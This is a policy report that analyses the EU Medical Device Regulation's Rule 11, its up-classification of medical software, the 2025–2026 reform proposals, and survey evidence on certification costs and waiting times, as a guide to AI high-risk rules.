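# Costs of Broad High-Risk Triggers for AI: Evidence from the EU's Reclassification of Medical Software

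## How the EU grades the risk of medical software

Under EU law, a smartphone app can be a medical device, just as a pacemaker is. An app that suggests a diagnosis, calculates a drug dose or monitors a disease falls under the same law, and its maker must meet that law's requirements before offering it in the EU. The app's risk class determines who checks the maker's work and how closely. The four classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III.

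The EU regulates medical software under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which replaced the Medical Device Directive (MDD, Directive 93/42/EEC) in May 2021. The MDR's new classification rule for software, Rule 11, moves much of the software that used to be in Class I into a higher class. This is usually called up-classification, meaning that an existing kind of product moves to a higher class because the rules changed, although the product did not. Makers of Class I software assess their own products, but from Class IIa upwards an outside organisation must examine the maker's work before the product goes on sale.

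### When software counts as a medical device

Article 2 of the MDR defines a medical device as any instrument, implant, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for one of several medical uses on people. These uses include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease, and compensating for an injury or disability. They also include controlling or supporting conception, so a contraception app counts as a device.

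Whether software counts as a medical device under the MDR depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer intends for it. This is established from the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation, and advertising and sales statements. A step counter for general fitness falls outside the MDR because the law excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. The same counter is covered if the manufacturer sells it for monitoring heart failure, even if the code is unchanged. General-purpose software is excluded even when a hospital uses it, so a spreadsheet that holds a ward's rota is not a medical device.

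*Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020) gives developers a rough test, taken from official guidance, for whether their software is a medical device. It most likely is if it does more with data than store, archive, communicate or search it, does so for a medical purpose, and is meant to benefit individual patients. A program that marks suspected tumours on X-ray images would probably pass this test, while one that only files the images would probably fail.

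The maker initially makes this decision, within limits. Article 7 forbids makers to suggest uses beyond the intended purpose that was assessed, so a maker cannot legally label a product cautiously and then advertise it for broader uses. National authorities can rule on borderline products, and the Commission can do so for the whole EU. An app offered online to people in the EU must comply wherever its maker is based. Hospitals that write software for their own use are partly exempt if they meet several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

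### How a product gets its class

The MDR defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but its classes rank products by risk only loosely. The manufacturer determines the class by checking the software's intended purpose against the classification rules in Annex VIII, without estimating the probability of harm from that particular product. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. Software that drives another device, or influences its use, takes that device's class, while standalone software is classified in its own right.

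*Medical Device Regulation* (Bianchini and Mayer, 2022) lists invasiveness, source of energy and potential toxicity as typical criteria in these rules. These criteria work well enough for a catheter, but stand-alone software doesn't touch anyone. Any harm it does comes mostly from the decisions people make based on its output, so Rule 11 is based on those decisions.

This kind of legal test, which puts any product that meets it into a category with heavier duties, is called a trigger. A trigger is broad when it depends on purpose or sector and so catches many products whose individual risk is low. The MDR does take some account of measured harm, since the Commission can reclassify a device or a group of devices based on new scientific evidence or information from incident reports and market checks. But that is a separate procedure, and under the ordinary rules a maker cannot use a clean safety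 record to get its device into a lower class.

### Who checks what

The CE mark shows that a device may be sold across the EU. The maker affixes the mark to declare that the product meets the law. No government agency grants it. Keutzer and Simonsson explain that the European Medicines Agency does not have the role for devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has.

Before that, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the requirements. In Class I the maker can normally do this alone. It compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling. Class I products that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments need an outside check, but only of that aspect. In the higher classes the maker must bring in a notified body, an independent public or private organisation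 that a national authority has designated to assess medical devices. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) counted 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR in October 2025, with 12 more applications pending.

Makers choose their own notified body and pay its fees. To keep them from seeking out a lenient one, the MDR bars them from applying to two at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose any earlier refusal by another.

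| Class | Who checks before sale | What the maker reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I | The maker alone, apart from the exceptions above | A surveillance report, updated when necessary, which authorities can ask to see |
| IIa | A notified body, which audits the maker's quality management system and reviews the documentation of at least one device in each category | A periodic safety report, at least every two years |
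| IIb | A notified body, as in IIa, but with a review of at least one device in each group of similar devices | A periodic safety report, at least every year |
| III | A notified body, which reviews the documentation of every device | A periodic safety report, at least every year |

The notified body stays involved after it issues the first certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years, and renewing it requires a new assessment. In between, the notified body audits the maker at least once a year and can also make unannounced visits. The maker must get its approval before changing the approved design or the claims made for the device. This requirement could burden makers of software much more than makers of hip joints, because developers revise software all the time. The notified body can also limit the intended purpose to certain groups of patients, require follow-up studies, or suspend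 the certificate.

Class III devices face some extra requirements, which guides for developers sometimes overstate. Article 54 of the MDR requires consulting an expert panel only for Class III implants and certain Class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, so the requirement doesn't cover software on its own. Keutzer and Simonsson list this review for the whole of Class III. A clinical investigation, meaning a study on human subjects, is the default in Class III, but there are exceptions, for instance for modified versions of a device that the same maker already sells. Keutzer and Simonsson describe it as always mandatory.

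### What Class I makers must do as well

Class I devices are also regulated. The general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR cover every class, and they include risk management, sound software development and usability. Every maker must have a quality management system, write technical documentation and keep that documentation available for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market. For software, according to Keutzer and Simonsson, the documentation includes a file on the software's life cycle and another on usability. Whatever the class, makers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

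The same goes for clinical evaluation, which newcomers tend to associate with high-risk products. It is a structured review of the clinical data on a device to check whether the device is safe, does what the maker claims and brings more benefit than risk. The maker can use published studies, earlier investigations or data from an equivalent device, and has to test the product on people only if those leave a gap. The maker decides how much evidence is enough and has to justify the choice in writing.

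The law holds a Class IIa app to much the same substantive standard as a Class I app. The difference is that a notified body reviews the file, returns every year, and receives more regular reports. How much this matters is partly an empirical question. A notified body can require any information it needs, and a maker who expects its justification to be reviewed may well gather more evidence than one who doesn't. Some of the added work in a higher class could therefore be work that the law already required in Class I but that makers had skimped on.

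A second complication is that the MDR raised the duties common to all classes at the same time as it moved software into higher classes. Bianchini and Mayer note that it generally removed none of the old requirements and added new ones, including stricter surveillance after sale and a named person in each company who is responsible for compliance. If an app moved from Class I under the MDD to Class IIa under the MDR, part of its maker's extra burden would have arisen even if the app had stayed in Class I, and only the rest is due to Rule 11. Surveys of what the MDR as a whole has cost companies combine the two, and most of the available evidence comes from surveys.

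### Why the EU replaced the old directive

The push for new rules came from a scandal over breast implants. For several years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse made its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved, and the implants harmed thousands of women around the world. By late 2011 the press and politicians were examining the whole European system. Other products had also caused problems, notably some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes. The European Commission traced these failures to insufficient clinical data, weak supervision of notified bodies, inconsistent reporting by manufacturers after sale, and poor coordination between countries.

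All three products were implants. The breast implants had also been through a notified body, so the fault lay in what happened after approval, and putting them in a higher class could not have fixed it. The scandal is a good argument for better notified bodies and closer surveillance, but a much weaker one for requiring software to go through a notified body at all. Bianchini and Mayer mention a more relevant motive for that requirement, which was to update the law for technology that had changed since the directives.

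Notified bodies also differed greatly between countries. National authorities and manufacturers told the European Commission that some examined clinical evidence far more thoroughly than others, and that their use of unannounced inspections varied. Notified bodies acknowledged these differences. Patients therefore had uneven protection, and manufacturers with strict assessors had to compete against those with lenient ones.

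Information was also lacking under the MDD. The EU's device database was closed to the public and to doctors, and nobody held consolidated figures on device safety across the EU. Researchers therefore still lack a proper baseline for judging whether devices became safer after 2021.

Under the old system, Europe offered a wider range of devices than other major markets and generally got new ones sooner, in some cases several years before the United States. But the European Commission notes that some products reached patients on too little evidence and later had to be withdrawn. EU legislators considered the system basically sound and kept its structure, including the notified bodies. They aimed to combine a high level of health protection with a working single market and support for innovation, and they expected the stricter requirements to burden most of those involved.

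The EU adopted the MDR in April 2017 as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive first has to pass into national law. The MDR was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year, to 26 May 2021, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The EU has since extended the transition for legacy devices, the products already cleared under the old directives.

Rule 11 remains in force, but the rules may soon change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR. One aim is to stop software from moving up a class when its impact on patients is limited, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en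 diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) puts the full Parliament's vote in December 2026.

### Why the case bears on AI

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, similarly sorts AI systems into categories, largely by what they are for, and requires makers of "high-risk" systems to meet a set of duties before sale. For medical AI, it uses the MDR's own classes. An AI-enabled device is generally high-risk if the MDR requires its maker to go through a notified body, which for software means Class IIa and above. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that lawmakers confirmed the high-risk status of such devices when they revised the AI Act this year, though the pending reform of the MDR could still make the device rules the main framework for them. The high-risk duties have been postponed and, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing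 *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, will start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, including most AI-enabled medical devices. Nobody can yet observe how the high-risk category affects makers of medical AI, but medical software has been subject to a comparable change since 2021.

The EU moved a large share of medical software into compulsory outside assessment. This report covers what followed for the companies that make the software and the patients who use it, and how much of that AI developers should expect from laws that assign duties in the same way.

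## How Rule 11 moved software out of the lowest class

The old directive, the MDD, had no classification rule specifically for software. It treated a stand-alone program as an "active" device, the legal term for a product that runs on a power source, so software makers had to apply rules written with machines in mind.

Those rules sorted devices by what they did to the body. A treatment device was placed above Class I if it delivered energy to the patient or moved medicines into or out of the body. A diagnostic device was placed above Class I if it sent energy into the body, showed where a radioactive tracer had gone, or allowed "direct diagnosis" or monitoring of vital processes such as breathing and heartbeat. All other active devices were in Class I. A program that matched symptoms to possible diseases did nothing to the body, so its maker could usually put it in Class I and sell it without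 an outside check.

Some software did rank higher. A program that ran an infusion pump took the pump's class, as it still does, and one that watched for dangerous heart rhythms could reach Class IIb. The term "direct diagnosis" was also ambiguous, since it could mean the diagnosis of any disease or only of problems with a vital process. The maker made the initial decision, and the narrower meaning kept its product in Class I.

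### What Rule 11 covers

Rule 11 classifies software by the decisions people make using its output. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) includes all the member states and is chaired by the Commission. It explains in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) that the harm to guard against comes from information that is wrong, incomplete or late.

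The main part of the rule, the decision clause, covers software whose information is "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". Such software is in Class IIa by default, in IIb if the decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm.

A separate clause puts software that monitors processes in the body in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger, as in intensive care. According to MDCG, this clause seldom matters by itself, because most monitoring software also informs decisions and so already meets the decision clause. The monitoring clause was meant to put software in the same class as monitoring equipment, but it covers all processes in the body, while the matching clause for equipment covers only vital ones.

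Whatever software remains is Class I.

Other rules can put software in an even higher class. An app for contraception is Class IIb. A system that makes its own diagnosis and adjusts the treatment accordingly is Class III. MDCG's example is depression therapy software that changes the therapy based on its own readings. If a specialist chooses the therapy instead, the software is Class IIa.

### Why so little software stayed in Class I

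The decision clause has no lower limit. Software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and software with that purpose nearly always provides information for a medical decision. MDCG describes the clause's wording as the typical "mode of action" of all medical device software. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, also compared the clause with the definition of a medical device and concluded that hardly any stand-alone software would remain in Class I. It cites EK-Med, a forum of German notified bodies, which expected higher classes "especially for apps".

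MDCG still gives two examples of Class I apps. One helps a user conceive by calculating fertile days from body temperature and menstruation dates. The other turns symbols into speech for people who cannot talk, for example because of cerebral palsy. Because classification depends on the stated purpose, the same fertility calculation would be Class IIb if sold as a way to avoid pregnancy.

The likelihood of harm plays almost no part in how Rule 11 classifies software. MDCG stresses that the risk of harm also has no bearing on whether software counts as a device. Under the decision clause, the step from class I to IIa has no harm condition, and the steps to IIb and III depend on what decisions "may" cause. A program that gives bad advice once in a million uses is in the same class as one that gives it once in fifty if the worst outcome is the same.

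When several parts of a single rule apply, the strictest one sets the class, just as when several rules apply. So if an app has nine harmless functions and one that estimates the risk of a stroke, the stroke function sets the class for the whole app. A maker can limit this effect by splitting the software into modules, since MDCG accepts that each module can have its own class. But the maker then has to define the boundaries between modules and show that the combination is safe, and it cannot leave out supporting features that affect the safety of the medical part.

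### The case for a strict rule

There are good reasons to leave likelihood out of the classification. Engineers can load a hip joint until it breaks and count the cycles, but software errors do not develop through wear. An error can be present from the day of release and affects every user who enters the same data. The maker of a new app has no record of how often it fails in ordinary use, so any figure would be the maker's own forecast. If that forecast set the class, makers would in effect decide whether anyone checked their work.

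The harm can also be fatal. A calculator that recommends too much insulin can send a person with diabetes into a coma. An app that classifies a melanoma as harmless can delay surgery until the cancer has spread. Under the MDD, a maker could self-certify products like these and sell them, and authorities would look at the evidence only afterwards, if at all.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, makes a similar point against the current reform plans, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from those checks, so it has an interest in the outcome, as do the trade associations on the other side.

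This is a convincing argument for outside assessment of insulin calculators and cancer apps, but a much weaker one for an app that predicts migraines, where a wrong answer usually does only minor, brief harm. Rule 11 still puts the migraine app in Class IIa, and most of the debate about reform is over products like it.

### How the official guidance softens the rule

Read literally, the decision clause would put a great deal of software in Class III, because many medical decisions could kill someone if they went badly enough. A May 2025 working draft of MDCG's revision reserves Classes IIb and III for software informing decisions that are "reasonably likely" to have the impact specified for that class when the software's information is wrong. This brings some consideration of likelihood back into the upper classes, but leaves the step from I to IIa unchanged.

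MDCG also borrows a matrix from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The forum published the matrix in 2014 in a document called N12, and EU legislators wrote Rule 11 partly to mirror it. The matrix combines how serious the patient's situation is with how much the software's information matters to their care. "Driving" care means guiding the next test or treatment, for instance by helping with a diagnosis or spotting early signs of disease. "Informing" care means offering options or background that won't prompt action soon. MDCG matches the combinations to EU classes as follows.

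| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as a stroke | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious, such as depression | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious, such as a seasonal allergy | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor might well be Class III on the rule's wording alone, because a bad ranking could plausibly contribute to a death. MDCG's guidance puts it in Class IIa because it only informs the doctor's choice.

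The matrix, however, puts six of its nine combinations in Class IIa and none in Class I. Three of those six are in the lowest of the forum's own four categories, but MDCG had to put them in IIa because Rule 11 allows nothing lower for software that informs decisions. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the rule means, so a cautious notified body can still insist on the literal text.

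### The Commission's rewrite and the industry's alternative

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025) includes a new Rule 11. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a conference where Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, explained the rule's aims. She said the Commission wants to keep low-impact software out of higher classes and to make classes follow clinical risk and the forum's categories more closely. She admitted that it was hard "to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", especially legal words, and invited suggestions.

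The new text reverses the starting point. Software is Class I unless its output meets one of these descriptions:

- Class III: the output is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible harm.
- Class IIb: the output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious harm or surgery, or it drives care in a critical situation.
- Class IIa: the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives care in a serious one, or it informs care in a critical or serious one.

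COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, proposes different wording for the rule in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). Its version would replace the distinction between driving and informing care with a test of whether a health professional oversees the software's output. Software for non-serious situations would be Class I with or without oversight. Software for serious or critical situations would be Class IIa with oversight. Without it, the software would be Class IIb in serious situations and Class III in critical ones.

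COCIR counts two arrangements as oversight. A professional can be "in the loop", approving or rejecting each output before anyone acts on it, or "on the loop", supervising how the software performs over time, for example on a dashboard that shows whether its accuracy is slipping. COCIR takes the idea from the AI Act and from N81, a document the international forum published in 2025. It criticises the Commission for relying on N12 even though the Commission's own staff paper had recommended aligning with N81, which gives less weight to "drive" and "inform" and more to practical control.

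### Two apps under the old, current and proposed rules

Suppose someone photographs a mole with a phone and an app reports whether it looks like melanoma. The app sends no energy into the body and a mole is not a vital process, so under the MDD its maker could choose Class I by reading "direct diagnosis" narrowly. Under Rule 11 the app informs a diagnostic decision, and a missed melanoma can kill, which points to Class III. MDCG puts melanoma software that works with a laser scanner in Class III, even though the scanner itself is only IIa. If an app only picks out moles for a doctor to examine, its maker could argue that it only drives care and so belongs in IIb.

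Suppose a person with diabetes enters a blood sugar reading into an app, which recommends an insulin dose that the person injects with a pen. This app was Class I under the MDD because it does not deliver the insulin itself. By the wording of Rule 11 alone, it is Class III, since an overdose can be fatal. With the matrix, it is most likely Class IIb, if insulin dosing counts as a serious rather than a critical situation, as COCIR classes it. If the software also drove a pump and adjusted the dose automatically, it would be a closed-loop system and Class III under a different rule.

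| Rule | Mole-checking app | Insulin dose calculator |
|---|---|---|
| MDD | I, or IIa on the wider meaning of "direct diagnosis" | I |
| Rule 11, word for word | III | III |
| Rule 11 with the MDCG matrix | III, or IIb if it only drives care | IIb |
| Commission text, December 2025 | III, or IIb if it only drives care | IIb, or III if the situation counts as critical |
| COCIR text, no professional oversight | III | IIb |
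| COCIR text, with professional oversight | IIa | IIa |

Neither app returns to Class I under any of the new proposals, and it would be odd if either did. The proposals differ on how much a doctor's involvement should count. Under the COCIR text, oversight lowers the mole-checking app by two classes. But a dermatologist "on the loop" might only watch monthly accuracy figures and never see a given patient's photo before the patient reads the result. COCIR insists that oversight must be real, not nominal, but its text would allow the same reduction whether the doctor checks every mole or only a dashboard, and those don't seem equally safe.

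COCIR would prefer no Class III for independent software, but it offers a fallback text under which both apps would be IIb without oversight. It argues partly from consistency, since hardware that diagnosed melanoma would be only IIb. It also points out that Class III normally requires a clinical investigation, whereas a study of existing images may give stronger evidence for diagnostic software and raise fewer ethical problems.

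Its other argument is that the top class, Class III, is nearly empty. In April 2026 it found three Class III software products in Eudamed, the EU's device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and take their class from the implant, not from Rule 11. The count is suggestive but probably incomplete, since according to Borrás in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, several parts of the database were only due to become compulsory the following month. It is also unclear why the class is so empty. Such software may not exist, or makers may describe their products so as to avoid the class.

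### Would the new text enlarge Class I?

The migraine app is a better test of the Commission's aim than the two apps above. Its situation is non-serious, and the Commission's Class IIa group includes software for "a non-serious situation" with no further condition. The app would therefore stay in Class IIa. Because the strictest matching part applies, no other wording in the rule could put it in a lower class. COCIR concludes from this that Class I would stay empty, even though it is the official starting point.

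The rule can also be read more generously. The Commission's text has separate phrases for driving and informing care in serious and critical situations, and these would be mostly redundant if the opening words of each group already covered every kind of software. The opening words may therefore apply only to software that treats or diagnoses by itself, as in the first column of the matrix. Software that drives or informs care in non-serious situations would then fit none of the three groups and end up in Class I. This covers two of the nine combinations, and probably the migraine app.

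But the words "treat or diagnose" don't appear in the groups, so a maker would have to persuade an authority that they are implied. Lawyers already disagree about the proposal. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes it as a targeted down-classification of software, while Borrás thinks it mostly confirms that almost all medical software is at least Class IIa, even in non-serious situations. COCIR and Borrás have the better argument on the proposal's current wording. Adding a few words to the Class IIa group would achieve what the Commission says it wants.

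The literal reading could shrink Class I. The speech app for people with cerebral palsy helps compensate for a condition, so the new rule's opening sentence covers it. It would then meet at least the "non-serious" description and move from Class I to IIa. The fertility app might stay in Class I, since wanting a child is not a disease.

Some of COCIR's other objections are less persuasive. It complains that the line between driving and informing care is too vague to decide which software stays in Class I, but in the Commission's text that line separates IIa from IIb in critical situations, never Class I from IIa. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Class I would be empty. COCIR also objects that makers could write "informs" into their stated purpose. They could write "for use under professional oversight" just as easily, although an auditor can at least check whether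 a doctor has the power to overrule the software. Finally, COCIR criticizes the phrase "risk of causing" as open to over-interpretation but keeps it in its own text.

It is right that the wording is vague. The forum's definition of informing care mentions both gathering information and providing options, and it isn't clear whether software must do both. Many programs give a single answer rather than options. If regulators require both, most software would count as driving care and fall in the stricter column.

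The concern extends beyond imaging companies. In *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, calls for an end to what it calls systematic up-classification under Rule 11. It is hard to say how many products any of these texts would move to a different class. According to a paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, the Commission decided that its proposal needed no impact assessment because the main features of the law would stay the same.

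The proposal does more to ease the requirements of Class IIa than to move software out of it. According to Borrás, certificates would lose their general five-year limit, routine audits would take place every two years, and makers could agree on future software updates with their notified body in advance. The package would also take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category. A company whose app stayed in IIa might gain more from these changes than from the new Rule 11.

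### Where the text stands

The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the result as largely the Commission's text with some changes. It does not mention Rule 11, and it is unclear whether the committee clarified the "non-serious situation" wording. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband accused the committee of missing a chance to improve patient safety.

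The member states agreed their own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The association welcomed some progress but again criticised the cut in independent checks. Instead of lowering requirements across the board, it suggested lighter and cheaper assessments for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. Rule 11 doesn't take a maker's track record into account.

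Parliament as a whole has not yet adopted its position. Before the committee voted, the Council of the EU reported that Parliament was aiming for early 2027. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a single text. Until that text takes effect, makers have to classify their software under the 2017 version of Rule 11.

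## What a higher class costs in money and time

Rule 11 puts an app that predicts migraines in Class IIa, so its maker now has to pay for a notified body's certificate and wait for it.

The most detailed recent prices are those reported by makers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission funded. Between January and March 2026, the institute asked companies about their costs and waiting times up to 31 October 2025. It used 213 replies, 152 from makers of medical devices. More than half of those 152 had fewer than 50 employees.

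The replies are useful but not a random sample. The institute distributed the survey link through authorities, trade associations and LinkedIn, so it can't tell how many companies saw it and didn't respond. Companies with a grievance had more reason to answer. The questions on certification costs also covered only certificates that makers already held, so the cost data leave out firms that gave up after seeing the price.

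### From clinical evaluation to certificate

The app's maker has to finish the clinical evaluation before applying. The institute asked each maker what the evaluation had cost for the last device it had certified.

| Class | Makers answering | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (ordinary) | 15 | €10,000 | €17,883 |
| IIa | 37 | €20,000 | €32,774 |
| IIb (not implanted) | 23 | €40,000 | €50,697 |
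| III | 19 | €50,000 | €77,446 |

The median doubles between Class I and Class IIa, but the extra €10,000 can't be read as the effect of the class, because the figures come from different firms with different products. It is also unclear what the 15 Class I firms were reporting, since an ordinary Class I device never gets a certificate. The highest figure is exactly €86,000 for each of the four kinds of Class I device, so some answers may be one firm's rough estimate entered several times. Every class needs a clinical evaluation, so moving up adds at most the cost of a more thorough one.

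The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), the staff paper behind its reform proposal, gives much higher estimates for clinical evidence, at €500,000 for a new Class IIa device and €125,000 for a modified one. The two estimates probably cover different things. The institute asked about drawing up the evaluation, which can rest on published studies, while the Commission's figure seems to include the cost of new ones. If the app's maker can rely on the literature, €20,000 is plausible. If the notified body insists on a new trial, the trial could cost several times as much as the certificate.

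Preparing the application took 6 to 12 months for 44% of device makers and more than a year for 39%. Makers then need a contract with a notified body, which took more than three months for 42% of them. The last stage, the assessment, takes longest. The median time reported for a quality-system certificate was 13 to 18 months, but a quarter of makers reported more than two years. The medians for the three stages add up to between 21 and 33 months, though some of that time goes to work that a Class I maker also has to do, such as writing the technical documentation.

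Notified bodies issue two kinds of certificate. A quality-system certificate covers the maker's processes and rests on a review of sample product files. A product certificate covers the file of one particular device. Makers reported these median costs:

| | Quality-system certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| First certificate, total | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| First certificate, notified body fees | €32,500 | €50,000 |
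| Yearly upkeep, total | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Yearly upkeep, notified body fees | €22,350 | €20,000 |

The average first costs are almost twice as high, at about €89,000 and €195,000, because a few certificates were very expensive, including one product certificate that cost €1.3 million. Ten makers reported the cost of renewing a quality-system certificate, with a median of €65,500. That is more than the median for a first certificate, though ten answers are too few to be reliable.

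The migraine app probably needs only the cheaper certificate. In its calculations, the Commission assigns product certificates to Class III devices and IIb implants, and treats other Class IIa and IIb devices as covered by a quality-system certificate. Adding the survey's two columns together therefore overstates the cost for most software.

For yearly upkeep, though, the Commission's estimate is higher than the makers'. It estimates that a micro or small firm pays €13,750 for the annual audit and another €36,000 for each product file the notified body reviews. Assuming one file a year, that is €49,750 in fees alone, more than twice the makers' median. The makers' figure seems the better guide for a firm with one app, because the sampling rules require notified bodies to cover a maker's whole range within the life of the certificate, and one review could be enough for a single product.

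### Why notified bodies report shorter waits

The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveys notified bodies, and all 51 then designated under the MDR answered for the same date. Among those that had issued a quality-system certificate, 6% said a new one usually took more than 18 months, compared with 45% among makers.

Part of the gap arises because each notified body's answer counts equally, whatever its size. According to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, two of its 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates and 33 had issued fewer than 300. If the largest bodies are also the slowest, most bodies can be quick while most makers face long waits. The two surveys also measured the wait for a contract differently. Notified bodies counted individual files and found that 64% had a contract within two months, whereas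 each maker picked one typical duration for all its applications.

The counts of applications and certificates are even harder to compare. By October 2025 the notified bodies had received about 33,100 applications and issued about 17,500 certificates. The makers reported 1,319 applications and 772 certificates. The gap of about 15,600 between the notified bodies' two figures doesn't measure how many products are still waiting, because the applications include 7,367 requests to change existing certificates, as well as applications that the notified bodies refused or makers withdrew. One application can also lead to several certificates. Only about 10,600 of the certificates were first certificates, and the rest presumably replaced earlier ones.

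Changes made up 59% of the applications that makers reported, against 22% in the notified bodies' count. The institute suspects that the two sides understand "application" differently, and that they may also group products differently when they count certificates. The notified bodies' own figures aren't consistent over time either. The Austrian National Public Health Institute reported in a later round that their running total of applications had dropped to 32,898 by February 2026. The total fell because a few bodies had changed how they counted.

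A shortage of assessors no longer seems to be the main reason for the wait. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reports that growth in certificates slowed in 2025 and that staffing at notified bodies fell because they had less work. Only 26 of the roughly 600 reasons that notified bodies gave for refusing applications were a lack of resources. The most common reason was that the product fell outside the kinds of device the body may assess, and a maker can lose several weeks before finding this out.

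Makers account for much of the delay. Only 14 of the 51 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they receive are complete. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, a trade summary of an earlier survey round, attributes 58% of the certification time to the maker and 42% to the notified body. These figures all come from notified bodies, which have little incentive to blame themselves and which decide what counts as complete. Among makers, 80% say they meet the deadlines they agree with their notified body, and both accounts could be true if the deadlines are generous.

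More assessors would therefore shorten the wait somewhat, but probably not by half. Most makers of former Class I apps would also be first-time applicants, with less practice at assembling a file that a notified body will accept.

### What an update costs

Makers can carry out small changes to a certified product themselves, but the notified body charges for assessing major ones. The Commission puts the average fee at €17,500 for a change to the quality system (range €10,000 to €25,000) and €52,500 for a change to a device's technical documentation (range €25,000 to €80,000).

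These fees weigh most on makers who update often, as software makers do. Most releases won't need approval. But the Commission concedes that there are no agreed criteria for a "substantial" change and that notified bodies differ in practice, so a maker often can't tell in advance whether a release will cost nothing or tens of thousands of euros. It therefore makes sense to save up improvements and submit them together once or twice a year, which spreads the fee over more changes but makes users wait longer for each one.

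How much a maker pays in fees depends on the device's class. The Commission's calculation applies the higher fee only to product certificates and assumes two such changes a year. On that assumption, the maker of a Class III melanoma app would pay €105,000 a year to keep improving it, more than it would typically have paid for the first certificate. The lower fee is a better guide for the Class IIa migraine app. The Commission assumes one quality-system change a year for a small firm and none for a micro firm, based on surveys of the whole industry. A small software company could easily need more.

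The Commission expects the reform's advance agreements on future updates to save only about 30% of current fees, because not every change would qualify and the agreements cost money to write and review.

### When a launch pays

A company deciding whether to certify an app has to set these costs against what it expects to earn. It should launch only if

*m × T > F + c × T + L*

where *m* is the yearly margin from the app before certification costs, *T* the number of years it can sell, *F* the first cost of certification, *c* the yearly upkeep and *L* the margin it loses while it waits. The same condition applies to a product already on sale, without the loss from waiting if it can stay on the market during the assessment. In the institute's survey, the reason makers gave most often for withdrawing a device was that its revenue didn't justify the cost of re-approval.

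If a maker pays the median price for both certificates, €150,000 at the start and €60,000 a year, and sells for five years, it spends €450,000, not counting the cost of delay. To break even, it needs a margin of €90,000 a year, or 4,500 users at €20 per user per year.

Several of the costs in that sum may be there twice. The largest is the product certificate, which a Class IIa app probably doesn't need. The "total" for each certificate should already contain the notified body's fees, and some makers may have put the clinical evaluation in there as well, so adding €20,000 for it on top could be wrong. A firm that holds both certificates may have reported the same staff time under each. Yearly upkeep may include fees for changes. The threshold moves a great deal depending on what goes in:

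| What the maker pays for | At the start | Per year | Margin needed per year | Users at €20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certificates, median total cost | €150,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 | 4,500 |
| Quality-system certificate, with the Commission's yearly fees | €50,000 | €49,750 | €59,750 | about 3,000 |
| Quality-system certificate, median total cost | €50,000 | €30,000 | €40,000 | 2,000 |
| Quality-system certificate, notified body fees only | €32,500 | €22,350 | €28,850 | about 1,450 |

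For the migraine app, the most reasonable central estimate of the threshold is 2,000 users if the maker needs no new clinical study. A study costing €500,000 would add €100,000 a year and raise the threshold to 7,000 users. Uncertainty about clinical evidence therefore matters more than disagreement over notified body fees.

A popular app can reach any of these thresholds, since even 7,000 paying users isn't many for a condition as common as migraine. An app for a disease that affects a few thousand people across Europe may reach none of them. Free apps, including those from universities and charities, have no margin, so someone has to cover the whole cost.

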